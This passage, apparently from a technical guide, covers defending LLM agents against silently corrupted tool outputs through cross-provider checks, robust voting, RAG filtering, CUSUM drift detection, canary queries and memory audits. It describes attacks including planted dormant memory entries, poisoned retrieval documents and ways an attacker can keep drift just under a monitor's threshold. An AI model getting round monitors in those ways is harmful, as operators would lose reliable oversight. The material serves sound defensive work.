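In 101 of these runs, the agent made a relevant check and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of the 101, every qualifying follow-up check was also corrupted. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the scoring program could find the correct answer in the evidence for only one of them. Most of these agents therefore had no correct evidence to use. At a probability of 100%, the program found no run in which the agent adopted the false answer without checking. A monitor that only counted checks would therefore have reported perfect behaviour, even though agents adopted the false answer after checking in 3–38% of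 the affected runs, depending on the protocol and task type.

A controlled test isolated the role of the evidence. It used 24 questions about three public tables covering penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, with 344 to 17,379 rows. Claude Haiku 4.5 first received a false result and gave a wrong answer. It then either started again from scratch or reviewed its earlier work, and received a new result that was either correct or false. The researchers ran each combination twice per question:

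| Second stage | New result correct | New result false |
|---|---|---|
| Retry from scratch | 48 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |
| Review of earlier work | 47 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |

The proxy altered only the requested figure, so the agent could have checked a false average by asking for the sum and the count. It never successfully made such a query when the new result was false, but it did so in 10 of 48 runs in the reviews with correct results.

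A monitor can make a different query itself, for example by reading the rows when the agent has asked for a total. In a scripted test of this approach on the ToxicBench tasks, the proxy altered every matching output. Reading the rows gave the right answer in all 108 single-table tasks where the corruption was valid, but in only 2 of 11 tasks with several tables, because the proxy altered the rows in the other nine.

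These results come from very small tables. The numerical tasks had 4 to 12 rows and the others 3 to 6, so an agent could read a whole table at once, which is impossible with a large company database. ToxicBench uses invented data and errors, and many of its 118 tasks are variants of one another. Every check also read the same files as the original call, so ToxicBench provides no evidence on how much a second provider helps.

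### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose three providers are each wrong 5% of the time, and the monitor accepts the value that at least two of them return. Suppose also that wrong providers return the same wrong value, which is the worst case for a vote. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. If all three copy one feed, they are wrong together and the chance is 5%.

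The chance is also 5% if only two of them share a feed, because those two outvote the third whenever the feed is wrong. The independent provider then doesn't improve the vote, but it is still useful if the monitor raises an alarm on any disagreement. It will contradict a false majority in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of cases, and only the 0.25% of cases in which all three are wrong will go unnoticed. The independent provider will also be the only one wrong in 4.75% of cases, so the monitor will raise an alarm on 9.5% of all values, and the majority will be correct in half of those cases.

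Separate equipment doesn't guarantee independent errors. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors that measured its angle to the airflow. Maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water inside them froze during the flight. According to BEA, the French air accident investigator, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet. The flight computer rejected any sensor that differed strongly from the other two, so it rejected the one that worked. The main cause of the accident was the crew's decision to test the stall protection at low altitude, but the protection failed because two sensors had frozen for the same reason.

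### Tracing shared origins

Data providers also often share a source. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared 55 stock websites and 38 flight websites using data from 2011. Eleven of the stock sites got their data from one company, Financial Content. One group of four flight sites gave identical values for every item they had in common, with an average accuracy of only 53%.

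For each group of suspected copiers, the researchers measured how much the sites overlapped in their fields, the stocks or flights they covered, and the values they gave. They also looked for partner logos, search forms embedded from another site, and queries that one site redirected to another. They then kept one site per group and took the most common value for each item. This raised accuracy from 86.4% to 92.7% for flights and from 90.8% to 92.3% for stocks. The flight result is stronger evidence because its reference values came from the airlines, while those for stocks came from a vote among five popular financial sites. The data is old, so the amount of copying may have changed, but an operator can still use the same methods.

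High agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, since two accurate providers will agree on most values. Shared errors are stronger evidence. If two independent providers are each wrong on 5% of items, both should be wrong on about 2 or 3 items in 1,000. If one copies the other, both will be wrong on about 50. An operator can count shared errors in a sample of items with known values and check whether the providers have outages at the same time or publish corrections with the same delay. A few shared errors can have causes other than copying, such as an ambiguous field that both providers misread. The simplest step is to ask each provider where it buys its data.

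Providers also often disagree when no data has been corrupted. The stock sites gave more than one value for 83% of items, even though Li and colleagues ignored small differences. They examined 25 items by hand and attributed 46% of the inconsistency to different definitions, such as a quarterly dividend on one site and an annual one on another. Outdated data explained 34%, and confusion about which company a stock symbol meant explained 6%. A monitor that compares two providers without first matching definitions and times will raise many false alarms.

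### Another model as the second source

Language models' errors are far from independent, which limits the value of asking several models and taking a vote instead of buying more data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

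*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are more accurate or share features. Even a Google model and one from Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The correlation limits what averaging can achieve too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. If n forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them is as good as averaging

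n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. For these three models, the result is 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range the study gives for human forecasters, it is 2.1.

These studies measured what models answer from their own knowledge. Models that all read the same corrupted tool output would also share its error, so their agreement would be even weaker evidence.

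### When a median or majority limits the harm

For numbers, the median always lies between the lowest and highest correct values if fewer than half of the values are corrupted. To push it above the highest correct value, an attacker would need to control the middle value and every value above it, which is more than half of the list.

Suppose three providers correctly report prices of $100.00, $100.20 and $100.30, and two corrupted ones each report $170. The median is $100.30, while the mean is $128.10. If one of the first three also reports $170, the median rises to $170.

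The guarantee that the median stays within the range of correct values is weak when those values are far apart. If three honest agencies give a stock risk scores of 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker makes two others report 1, the median falls from 3 to 2. That is still within the range of the honest scores, but the stock now appears suitable for a cautious user.

Names and categories have no median, so the monitor has to use a majority. If more than half of the providers return the correct name, no attack on the others can change the result. The monitor must recognise different spellings of the same name, or it will split the correct votes. Whether it uses a median or a majority, it should count providers that share an origin as one source. Otherwise, if three of five providers share a feed, corrupting that feed is enough to defeat either rule.

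### Retrieval with some corrupted documents

Search results are harder to combine because documents rarely state the same fact in the same form. A few bad documents can also be enough to mislead the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) altered passages after retrieval and measured how often the false content fooled the model. The rate was 0.4% with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

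Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a defence that looks for the largest group of documents that do not contradict one another:

1. The model answers the question separately from each document, and the software drops documents that don't contain an answer.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents with no marked pair. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
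4. The model answers the question again, using only that set.

The main tests placed a hidden instruction in one document. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents per question from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, accuracy was:

| Condition | All documents used | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Attack on the top-ranked document | 31.2% | 59.6% |
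| Attack on the lowest-ranked document | 41.0% | 65.4% |

Shen and colleagues report similar trends for documents with false statements, which are closer to silent corruption.

They also prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no corrupted documents if at most a fifth are corrupted, there are enough documents and the contradiction checker is accurate enough. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half are corrupted. With eight good documents out of ten, the checker must report false contradictions in fewer than 6.25% of comparisons between good answers, and this limit gets tighter as the number of good documents grows. The checker they used has an error rate of about 9% on a standard test of ordinary sentence pairs and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. These rates are not directly comparable with the limit because the tests use other texts and include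 other kinds of error, but an operator should not assume that the guarantee applies.

A second approach combines results from small samples of documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several sets of three from the retrieved texts and aggregates their numerical representations. Its default test retrieves eight texts and corrupts one of them (20%, rounded down). Of the 56 possible sets of three, 35 (62.5%) leave out the corrupted text. With two corrupted texts, only 20 sets (36%) would be clean. A simple vote over the sets could then fail even with six correct texts out of eight, but PRA-RAG's own aggregation rule may tolerate more corruption.

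Any method that relies on agreement between documents can mistake copies for independent support. An attacker can publish the same false claim on several pages, and many news sites reprint the same agency report, so the monitor should count copies as one source. Searching for contradictions does little against slanted text, because a report that leaves out a company's debt may not contradict one that mentions it.

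## Detecting gradual drift in tool outputs

The checks described so far examine one output at a time or compare outputs from the same moment. Gradual drift can pass them all because no single change is large enough to stand out. To detect it, a monitor has to compare new outputs with a stored record of earlier ones. The result depends largely on which earlier outputs are used as the baseline.

### Why the baseline matters

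Suppose a tool reports one figure a day, and the monitor measures its error as the difference from a second provider. On clean data this difference varies a little around zero. The monitor expresses it in standard deviations, so an error of 1 is about as large as the ordinary variation. Then the error starts to grow by 0.1 a day. Leaving out the ordinary variation, four checks give these results:

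| Check | Value on day 15 | Value on day 30 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change since the previous day, limit 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | never |
| Difference from the mean of the previous seven days, limit 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | never |
| Difference from a frozen reference, limit 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | day 31 |
| Cumulative sum of differences from a frozen reference, limit 5 | 5.5 | – | day 15 |

The daily change stays at 0.1 however large the total error becomes. Comparing each value with the seven-day mean is little better, because the mean lags the drift by four days and the difference stays at 0.4. At this rate of drift, the window must cover at least 60 days for the difference to exceed 3.

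The check on consecutive steps that Wu and colleagues tried in the replay study has the same weakness. It flagged a step if any stock's risk score had moved by more than 1 point since the step before:

| Steps corrupted | Steps flagged | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.9% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 40.9% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The prediction assumes that each step has an independent probability p of corruption. The score changes only when a clean step follows a corrupted one or a corrupted step follows a clean one. Each case has probability p(1 − p), for a total of 2p(1 − p).

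Half of the expected alarms come when the corruption stops, so these rates are not detection rates in the usual sense. At p = 75%, the rule should flag a quarter of the corrupted steps and three quarters of the clean ones. The operator can still learn from an alarm that something is wrong with the source, but not which of the two outputs to distrust. The study did not test a gradual ramp, but the rule would also miss one if each step stayed within 1 point.

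### Adding up small deviations

The last check in the first table is the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. After each output, the monitor computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. Here z_t is the deviation from a frozen reference in standard deviations, and S starts at 0. The allowance k is subtracted every time, so ordinary variation pulls the sum back towards zero. The threshold h sets how much evidence the monitor needs before an alarm. After an alarm, the sum starts again from 0.

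The example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. For the first five days, the error is at most 0.5 and the sum stays at 0. Day 6 adds 0.1, day 7 adds 0.2, and so on. The sum is 4.5 on day 14 and 5.5 on day 15, when the error is only 1.5.

A slower drift takes longer to detect, but the error is smaller when the alarm comes. If the error grows by 0.01 a day, CUSUM raises an alarm on day 82, at an error of 0.82, while a limit of 3 on the single value takes until day 301. For a drift of s per day, the error at the alarm is roughly

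k + √(2 × h × s)

The formula above detects only upward drift, so the monitor needs a second sum with −z_t for downward drift.

An output with several fields can have one sum per field or a single combined one. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use a combined measure for industrial control systems:

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where r is the list of deviations and Σ describes how the deviations vary together on clean data. This measure also rises when two fields that normally move together start to move apart. It is never negative, and for m fields its clean average is m. The allowance therefore has to be larger than m, or the sum will grow until it causes a false alarm, however high the threshold.

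### Time between false alarms

Ordinary variation will eventually push the sum over the threshold even if the data stays clean. The relevant measure is the average time between false alarms. For independent, normally distributed variation, a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of days until an alarm as

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

where Δ is the constant error minus k, and b = h + 1.166. If the error equals k, the result is b². With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this gives:

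| Constant error (standard deviations) | Average days until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 938 |
| 0.25 | 142 |
| 0.4 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms much more than it delays detection. At h = 8, the average time between false alarms rises from 938 days to about 19,000, while the average delay in detecting an error of 1 rises from 10 days to 16. In the noise-free example with a growing error, the alarm comes on day 18 instead of day 15. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) compares detectors for power grids on the same two measures, average delay and average time between false alarms.

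An operator will usually need the higher threshold, because most tools return more than one figure. A monitor that tracks ten stocks in both directions runs 20 sums. If these are independent and each produces a false alarm every 938 days, the monitor will produce one about every 47 days.

The approximation can greatly underestimate how often false alarms occur on real data. Share prices, sales and news volumes have weekly and seasonal patterns, and a run of high values can last for weeks without any fault. The operator should remove known patterns, then set h by running the monitor on past clean data.

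This takes more clean data than it might seem. If a monitor raises no alarm in n independent clean records, the highest false alarm rate per record that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) uses this formula to show that 2 clean records can only rule out rates above 78%, and 12 only those above 22%. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 clean records without an alarm.

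### What an attacker can do without an alarm

Gradual drift may come from a broken data feed or from an attacker, who may know the monitor's settings. Engineers who protect power grids, water systems and factories have studied such attackers for years. Murguia and Ruths derive an upper bound on how far an attacker who falsifies sensor readings can push a physical process without causing an alarm, for both CUSUM and a detector that judges one measurement at a time. They illustrate the method with a simulated chemical reactor.

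For a tool output, the basic limit follows from the CUSUM formula. Each day the sum grows by at least z_t − k, so if no alarm has occurred after n days, then

z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n ≤ n × k + h

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, CUSUM limits undetected errors to a total of 20 over 30 days, while a daily limit of 3 would allow up to 90. But CUSUM alone would allow an error of up to 5.5 on the first day, so it is best to use the daily limit to catch sudden errors and CUSUM to catch lasting ones.

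Neither check catches a small constant error. If an attacker replaces the tool's figure so that z_t is exactly 0.4 every day, the sum stays at 0 and the alarm never goes off. The 60-day average for this error in the earlier table applies only when the error is added to ordinary variation, as it would be with a faulty feed. An attacker who controls the reported value can remove that variation.

The strongest attack described in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) first raises the sum to the threshold and then holds it there. In the running example, the attacker adds one error of 5.5 and then an error of 0.5 every day. The paper proposes also testing whether the deviations look random. On clean data, about half of them should be positive, so the chance of ten positive deviations in a row is only 1 in 1,024. To pass this test, an attacker has to mix in deviations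 with the opposite sign, which reduces the total error.

Whether the remaining error matters depends on the tool. If two providers' figures normally differ by about 2%, an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations permits a permanent error of 1%. This is probably harmless for a share price in a long-term plan, but not for a trading agent that earns less than 1% per trade. The bounds from control engineering are also stronger than any available for AI agents, because they rest on equations for how the physical process responds to a false reading. No such equations exist for a language model, so CUSUM can limit the error in the tool output but not its effect on the agent's decision.

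### Genuine change and safe updates

A frozen reference becomes outdated when the world changes, such as when a stock becomes riskier or a shop loses customers. If the monitor compares the shop's sales today with last year's, it will raise an alarm whether the decline is real or false.

The running example measures the difference between two providers' figures rather than either figure itself, because a genuine change moves both and leaves the difference near zero. The operator uses the normal size of the difference as a fixed baseline, since it should stay stable much longer than the price or the sales figure. This works only if the second provider is independent. Without a second provider, an alarm shows only that the figures have changed, and a person has to find out why.

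Even a good reference needs occasional updates. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or their inputs adapt. But updating the reference automatically, for example by replacing it each month with the previous month's average, lets slow drift through. If the error grows by 0.01 a day, the first monthly update sets the reference to 0.155. Over the next 30 days the measured deviation rises from 0.155 to 0.445, staying below the allowance of 0.5, and the same happens every month. After a year the true error is 3.65 and the monitor has never raised an alarm, whereas CUSUM with a frozen reference would have raised one on day 82.

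Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyze how an attacker can exploit such updates. Their detector keeps the average (centre) of n past data points and flags any new point farther than a radius r from it. Each accepted point then moves the centre slightly. The best strategy for the attacker is to send points that lie just inside the radius, always in the same direction. Each one moves the centre by r/n. If n stays fixed, the effort is proportional to the distance. With n = 100, moving the centre by three radii takes 300 points. If the detector never forgets old data, each new point has less weight than the last, and the same shift takes about

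100 × (e³ − 1) ≈ 1,900 points

but such a detector also adapts very slowly to genuine change.

The attack has a limit if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the data, because honest points pull the centre back. The two forces balance at an average shift of about

ν ÷ (1 − ν)

radii. At a share of 5%, this is only 0.05 radii, and at 50% it is a full radius. The limit is useful for a baseline built from many independent sources, such as the tone of news from 40 outlets. It offers no protection for a baseline built from a single tool, because an attacker who controls that tool supplies all the data.

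These results suggest that the monitor should never update a reference from the tool's own recent outputs without outside confirmation. They also suggest that the operator should keep the old version and compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, since many small, plausible updates can add up to a large change.

### Tests on agents

No published experiment seems to have tested a sequential detector such as CUSUM on slowly corrupted tool outputs of a language-model agent, so the case for using one rests on statistics and on experience in other fields. Several recent studies come close to such a test, and most confirm that the choice of baseline is critical.

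*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tested detection of gradual drift in an agent's choice of tools. The agent, a scripted stand-in for a language model, mostly chose safe tools for 50 steps. Over the next 200 steps, it chose riskier but still permitted tools at a steadily rising rate. Rules that checked each action separately never raised an alarm. A measure of how far the agent's choices had moved from those in the first 50 steps raised one an average of 126 steps into the drift, when about 63% of the shift had happened. A real model would behave less regularly, so detection would probably be harder.

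*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to 2,823 recorded agent runs. The monitor learned from healthy runs to predict each step from the steps before it, and CUSUM added up the prediction errors. It detected 66–86% of sudden goal changes in four of five datasets, but it and every other monitor based on step-by-step prediction missed slow ones. This is probably because the predictions shift along with the drift, so each step adds almost nothing to the sum. To detect slow drift, CUSUM needs to add up deviations from a fixed reference.

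Dubey also found that the monitor could not detect a wrong value that looked plausible without an outside reference, and that it had to be recalibrated for each agent. A monitor calibrated on a Qwen model and applied to a Llama model did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. When the monitor was calibrated on the Llama model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

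Şenol tested how well CUSUM and four other detectors could detect a fall in accuracy in 100-turn dialogues, in which a model had to keep track of a budget, an inventory or a similar record. Every turn had an exact answer, and in some dialogues the questions became harder at a planned point, which lowered accuracy. CUSUM on a 20-turn average detected the fall within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A later version, which compared single answers with a fixed baseline from the first 30 turns, detected the fall in 14 and 15 of 18, respectively. For Llama-3, it also raised an alarm in 3 of 12 dialogues without a planned change. Part of the difference between the versions is because the first could not raise an alarm before turn 40.

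In a second condition, the model received the full conversation history instead of a correct summary of the record. Accuracy then fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, before either version had a usable baseline. A monitor can also lack a usable baseline if the tool is already corrupted when monitoring starts, because it records the corrupted outputs as normal. The operator therefore has to confirm the initial baseline by other means.

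The clearest test of gradual drift, *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026), used simulated robots instead of language models. Each robot ran normally for 300 steps, and then Hong added an error to its velocity readings that grew at every step. A program predicted each reading, and a detector raised an alarm when the prediction errors were unusually large. The detection rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% within a narrow range of drift speeds, and the detector treated slower drift as normal variation. One fragile robot fell over before any alarm. At one drift speed, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detector needed about 50 steps of corrupted data. Gradual corruption can therefore cause damage before a monitor has enough evidence to detect it, so the operator should consider the harm from a late alarm when choosing h.

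Hong also tested an error that rose and fell in a regular wave, and no detector caught it at any strength. The comparison with the growing error is somewhat uneven, because at the same setting of 0.01, the growing error reached 7 by the end of the run, while the wave never exceeded 0.01. CUSUM with a frozen reference can detect only some waves. Without ordinary variation, a wave with a height of 1 standard deviation and a period of 100 days raises the sum to about 11, well above a threshold of 5. With a period of 10 days, the sum never exceeds 1.1.

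### Test queries with known answers

An operator can avoid the problem of genuine change by asking the tool questions whose answers cannot change. The operator might ask a market-data tool for a stock's closing price on a date five years ago, or a company database for the total of a closed account. If the answer changes, the cause must be the tool or a correction to the record.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses questions with known answers, called canaries, to look for hidden behaviour in a language model. The method adds two questions from a pool of ten to each prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", and compares the replies with four stored replies per question. The same idea should work for a data tool, where the monitor can usually require the output to match the stored answer exactly.

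The main limitation is coverage. If a fault affects 5% of a tool's records at random, 20 test queries will include at least one wrong record with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and 60 queries on different records will do so with a probability of about 95%. Asking the same 20 questions again covers no new records. A fault that affects only recent data will not appear in answers about old data at all. An attacker may also recognize the test queries and answer them correctly, so they should have the same form as the agent's own queries and arrive at irregular times.

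Search engines and sub-agents sometimes give wrong answers even when nothing is wrong with them. In that case, a single wrong answer means little and the monitor has to track the share of correct ones. A version of CUSUM for yes-or-no results, which *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses to decide when an agent should stop reusing stored reasoning, gives each answer a score. Suppose a sub-agent normally answers 80% of the test questions correctly, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 60%. The scores are

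- wrong answer: ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = +0.69
- right answer: ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) = −0.29

When 80% of answers are correct, the sum falls on average and stays near zero. When 60% are correct, it rises by about 0.10 per question on average and reaches a threshold of 5 after about 48 questions. The same scoring can track how often a search tool returns only favourable reports.

Şenol's analysis shows roughly how many questions a simpler check needs. With a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, a single comparison of recent accuracy with a normal level of 80% can detect falls of at least 24 percentage points from 20 answers, 10 points from 120 and 5 points from 360. If the monitor repeats the comparison at each of 67 turns and keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%, these minimums rise to 38, 15 and 9 points. One agent may not ask enough questions to detect a small decline, so operators should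 pool test results from all agents that use the same tool.

### Slow change in text

A tone score is a number, so CUSUM can use it directly. The best input is again a difference, here the average tone of the reports the tool returns about a company minus the average tone of an independent collection of reports about it. Bad news lowers both averages, while a growing bias in the tool's selection or wording affects only the first. The same model has to score both sets of reports.

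A monitor can also compare the whole distribution of scores instead of the average. *Recursive Governance* (2026) names two standard tests for this. The population stability index sorts the scores into groups and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

over the groups. Suppose that 20% of a tool's reports used to be negative, 50% neutral and 30% positive, and that the shares are now 10%, 45% and 45%. The index is 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.06, or about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are unimportant and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift, so this one would deserve a closer look.

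The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the example, the share of reports that are neutral or negative falls from 70% to 55%, a gap of 0.15. For continuous scores, a gap this large is significant at the 5% level once each period has about 165 reports. Both tests need a fixed baseline period, because comparing each month only with the one before would hide slow drift.

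Embeddings extend this approach to changes that a tone score doesn't capture. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts on similar subjects have similar lists. The monitor can store the average embedding from a clean period, measure each new text's distance from it, and test whether these distances have changed. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of medical agents, lists embedding comparisons and statistical tests on incoming data as signs of a well-protected system, provided the operator also acts on the warnings.

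Embedding drift is probably a weak signal of slanted text. Embeddings mainly reflect what a text is about, so a new topic in the news can change them far more than a gradual change in framing does. "Sales rise again" and "Sales growth collapses" are about the same subject and may have similar embeddings. *Recursive Governance* applies embeddings to an agent's written reasoning rather than to its sources, and describes a shift even there as a necessary but not sufficient signal. A large, lasting shift justifies a review, but a stable average embedding is not evidence that the text is balanced.

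Setting the threshold is also harder for text than for numbers. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical methods often need to know the distribution of clean data, which is impractical for free text. It proposes a monitor that places virtual bets on how the next texts will differ from earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the monitor should not make a profit. In the simplest version, a monitor that starts with 1 unit and raises an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This limit holds only if the bets are fair on clean data, which again requires a trustworthy reference.

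### Slow change through memory

An agent's memory can carry a tool's error into later sessions, even after the tool is working again. According to *MemoryDojo* (2026), the effects can accumulate, since each session starts from the memory that the previous one left.

An agent's memory can also act as a moving baseline, with the same problem as the seven-day mean. Suppose an agent notes the normal delivery time each week, and the tool's figures slowly rise. The agent compares each new figure with last week's note, finds little difference and writes a new note with a slightly higher value.

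The replay study provides little evidence of such accumulation. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 clean tool outputs but the memory from the corrupted run, decision divergence was 0.186. They describe this as 49% of the full effect, but it is only 0.012 above the repeat divergence of 0.174. In five of the seven models, divergence was also lower in the second half of the conversations than in the first. However, the agents' memory had only four short fields, and the tool corruption was constant. An agent with a large store of notes may behave differently.

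Larger memories can have strong effects. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight models five or six notes about the user's private life, then a professional task that required a tool call. In one example, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent chose a "quick" instead of a "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue. When the notes expressed such a preference, the models chose worse values for 38–83% of the critical settings, compared with 5–12% when the notes were neutral.

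Dabas and colleagues selected the 105 scenarios to produce the largest possible effect, so these rates do not measure how common the problem is in practice. Part of the effect came from words shared by the notes and the tool settings. When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. They also found that a small share of biased notes could have almost the full effect. They tested fixed sets of notes, not a memory that builds up over time, but this result suggests that the harm may appear suddenly, after a few bad entries, even if the memory changes slowly.

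Attackers can deliberately plant entries in an agent's memory. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes some known attacks whose entries stay inactive until a sensitive topic comes up or several sessions have passed, and another that combines individually harmless fragments. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents retrieved a planted entry in 94–98% of tasks close to its subject, but in only 13–18% of unrelated tasks. When they retrieved it in a related task, it affected their behaviour in 60% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 89% for Gemini 3.1. A planted entry can therefore have no visible effect for weeks, until a user asks about a related subject. *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that the effect of planted experiences lasts until someone cleans or rebuilds the memory.

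A monitor on tool outputs cannot detect any of this once the tool returns correct data again. The operator can check the memory itself by keeping a frozen copy from a trusted date and running the same test tasks with that copy and with the current memory. The tasks should cover every subject on which the agent makes important decisions, because a planted entry may affect only one of them. If the results differ by more than repeated runs with the same memory do, the operator can look for the entries responsible by removing one at a time and rerunning the task. This takes one run per retrieved entry, and more if the model's outputs vary. The search takes fewer runs if the agent records which tool output each note came from and when.

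## Checking the agent's decisions

A monitor can still catch corruption that passes every check on the tool output if the agent's decision breaks a requirement the operator already knows. For example, an agent that pays invoices should not pay more than the purchase order allows, and a financial adviser should not recommend speculative stocks to a cautious saver. The monitor can check such requirements without knowing what went wrong earlier.

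For example, the one-point shifts in the replay study pass a reference check with a tolerance of 1. If they lead the agent to recommend an unsuitable stock, checking the stock's true risk score against the user's limit still raises an alarm. Decision checks also cover cases in which the agent looked for more evidence but still got the answer wrong. Human annotators confirmed four such cases in *When Tools Silently Lie*.

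### A quality score that stayed flat

Many operators already score their agents' decisions, but for quality rather than safety. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models, criticises the field for relying on accuracy scores such as NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). NDCG measures how close a ranked list comes to the best possible one. Each product has a quality grade g, and products further down the list count for less. In its simplest form, the score for a list of k products is

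DCG = g₁ ÷ log₂ 2 + g₂ ÷ log₂ 3 + … + g_k ÷ log₂ (k + 1)

NDCG = DCG ÷ (DCG of the best possible list)

A perfect list scores 1. In the replay study by Wu and colleagues, the grades came from an expert ranking of the stocks by utility, which did not exclude stocks above the user's risk limit.

Corrupted tool outputs hardly changed the NDCG score. Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean fell from 0.744 to 0.723 and GPT-5.2's from 0.728 to 0.727, while Gemma 3 12B's rose from 0.651 to 0.707. An operator who watched only NDCG would have seen no problem with the first two models and an improvement in the third. The score stayed flat partly because some risky stocks, including Amazon and Simon Property, had high grades for quality.

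To test whether this overlap explained the whole result, Wu and colleagues reassigned the risk scores so that the stocks with the lowest quality grades became the riskiest, then reran the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. NDCG kept about 95% of its clean value, but the share of steps with an unsuitable stock rose only from 88.7% to 91.7%, so there was little additional harm for NDCG to reflect. They also shuffled the risk scores at random, but the shuffled scores happened to have the same correlation with quality as the original ones (−0.41). Neither test rules out that NDCG would fall clearly in a market where risky products are also low in quality.

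In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) describe the general mistake as treating an evaluation result as sufficient evidence for claims beyond what it measured. A stable NDCG is evidence that the list stayed close to the expert ranking, but not that it suited the user.

### Giving unsuitable products no credit

The safety-penalised form, sNDCG, gives a grade of zero to every product above the user's risk limit and then repeats the calculation, so the best possible list now contains only suitable products.

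Suppose a cautious user has a limit of 2, and the agent recommends two of these four products:

| Product | Risk score | Quality grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bond fund | 1 | 3 |
| Water company | 2 | 2 |
| Chip maker | 4 | 3 |
| Airline | 4 | 2 |

A list with the bond fund first and the water company second has a DCG of 3 + 2 ÷ 1.585 = 4.26. The best possible list contains the two products with a grade of 3 and has a DCG of 4.89, so the NDCG is 0.87. The chip maker followed by the airline has the same grades in the same order and therefore the same score:

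| Recommended list | NDCG | sNDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Bond fund, water company | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Chip maker, airline | 0.87 | 0 |
| Chip maker, bond fund | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The third list has a perfect NDCG even though its first recommendation is unsuitable. The first list has a higher sNDCG than NDCG because the penalty also removes the chip maker from the best possible list. The two scores therefore have different scales, and an operator should compare each one only with its own value on clean data.

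Wu and colleagues make this comparison with a preservation ratio, the score on corrupted data divided by the score on clean data. A ratio of 1 means that the corruption had no effect on the score:

| Model | NDCG, clean | NDCG, corrupted | Reported ratio | sNDCG, clean | sNDCG, corrupted | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.467 | 0.290 | 0.573 |
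| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 1.046 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 | 0.707 | 1.249 | 0.383 | 0.218 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 | 0.700 | 1.115 | 0.384 | 0.305 | 0.700 |
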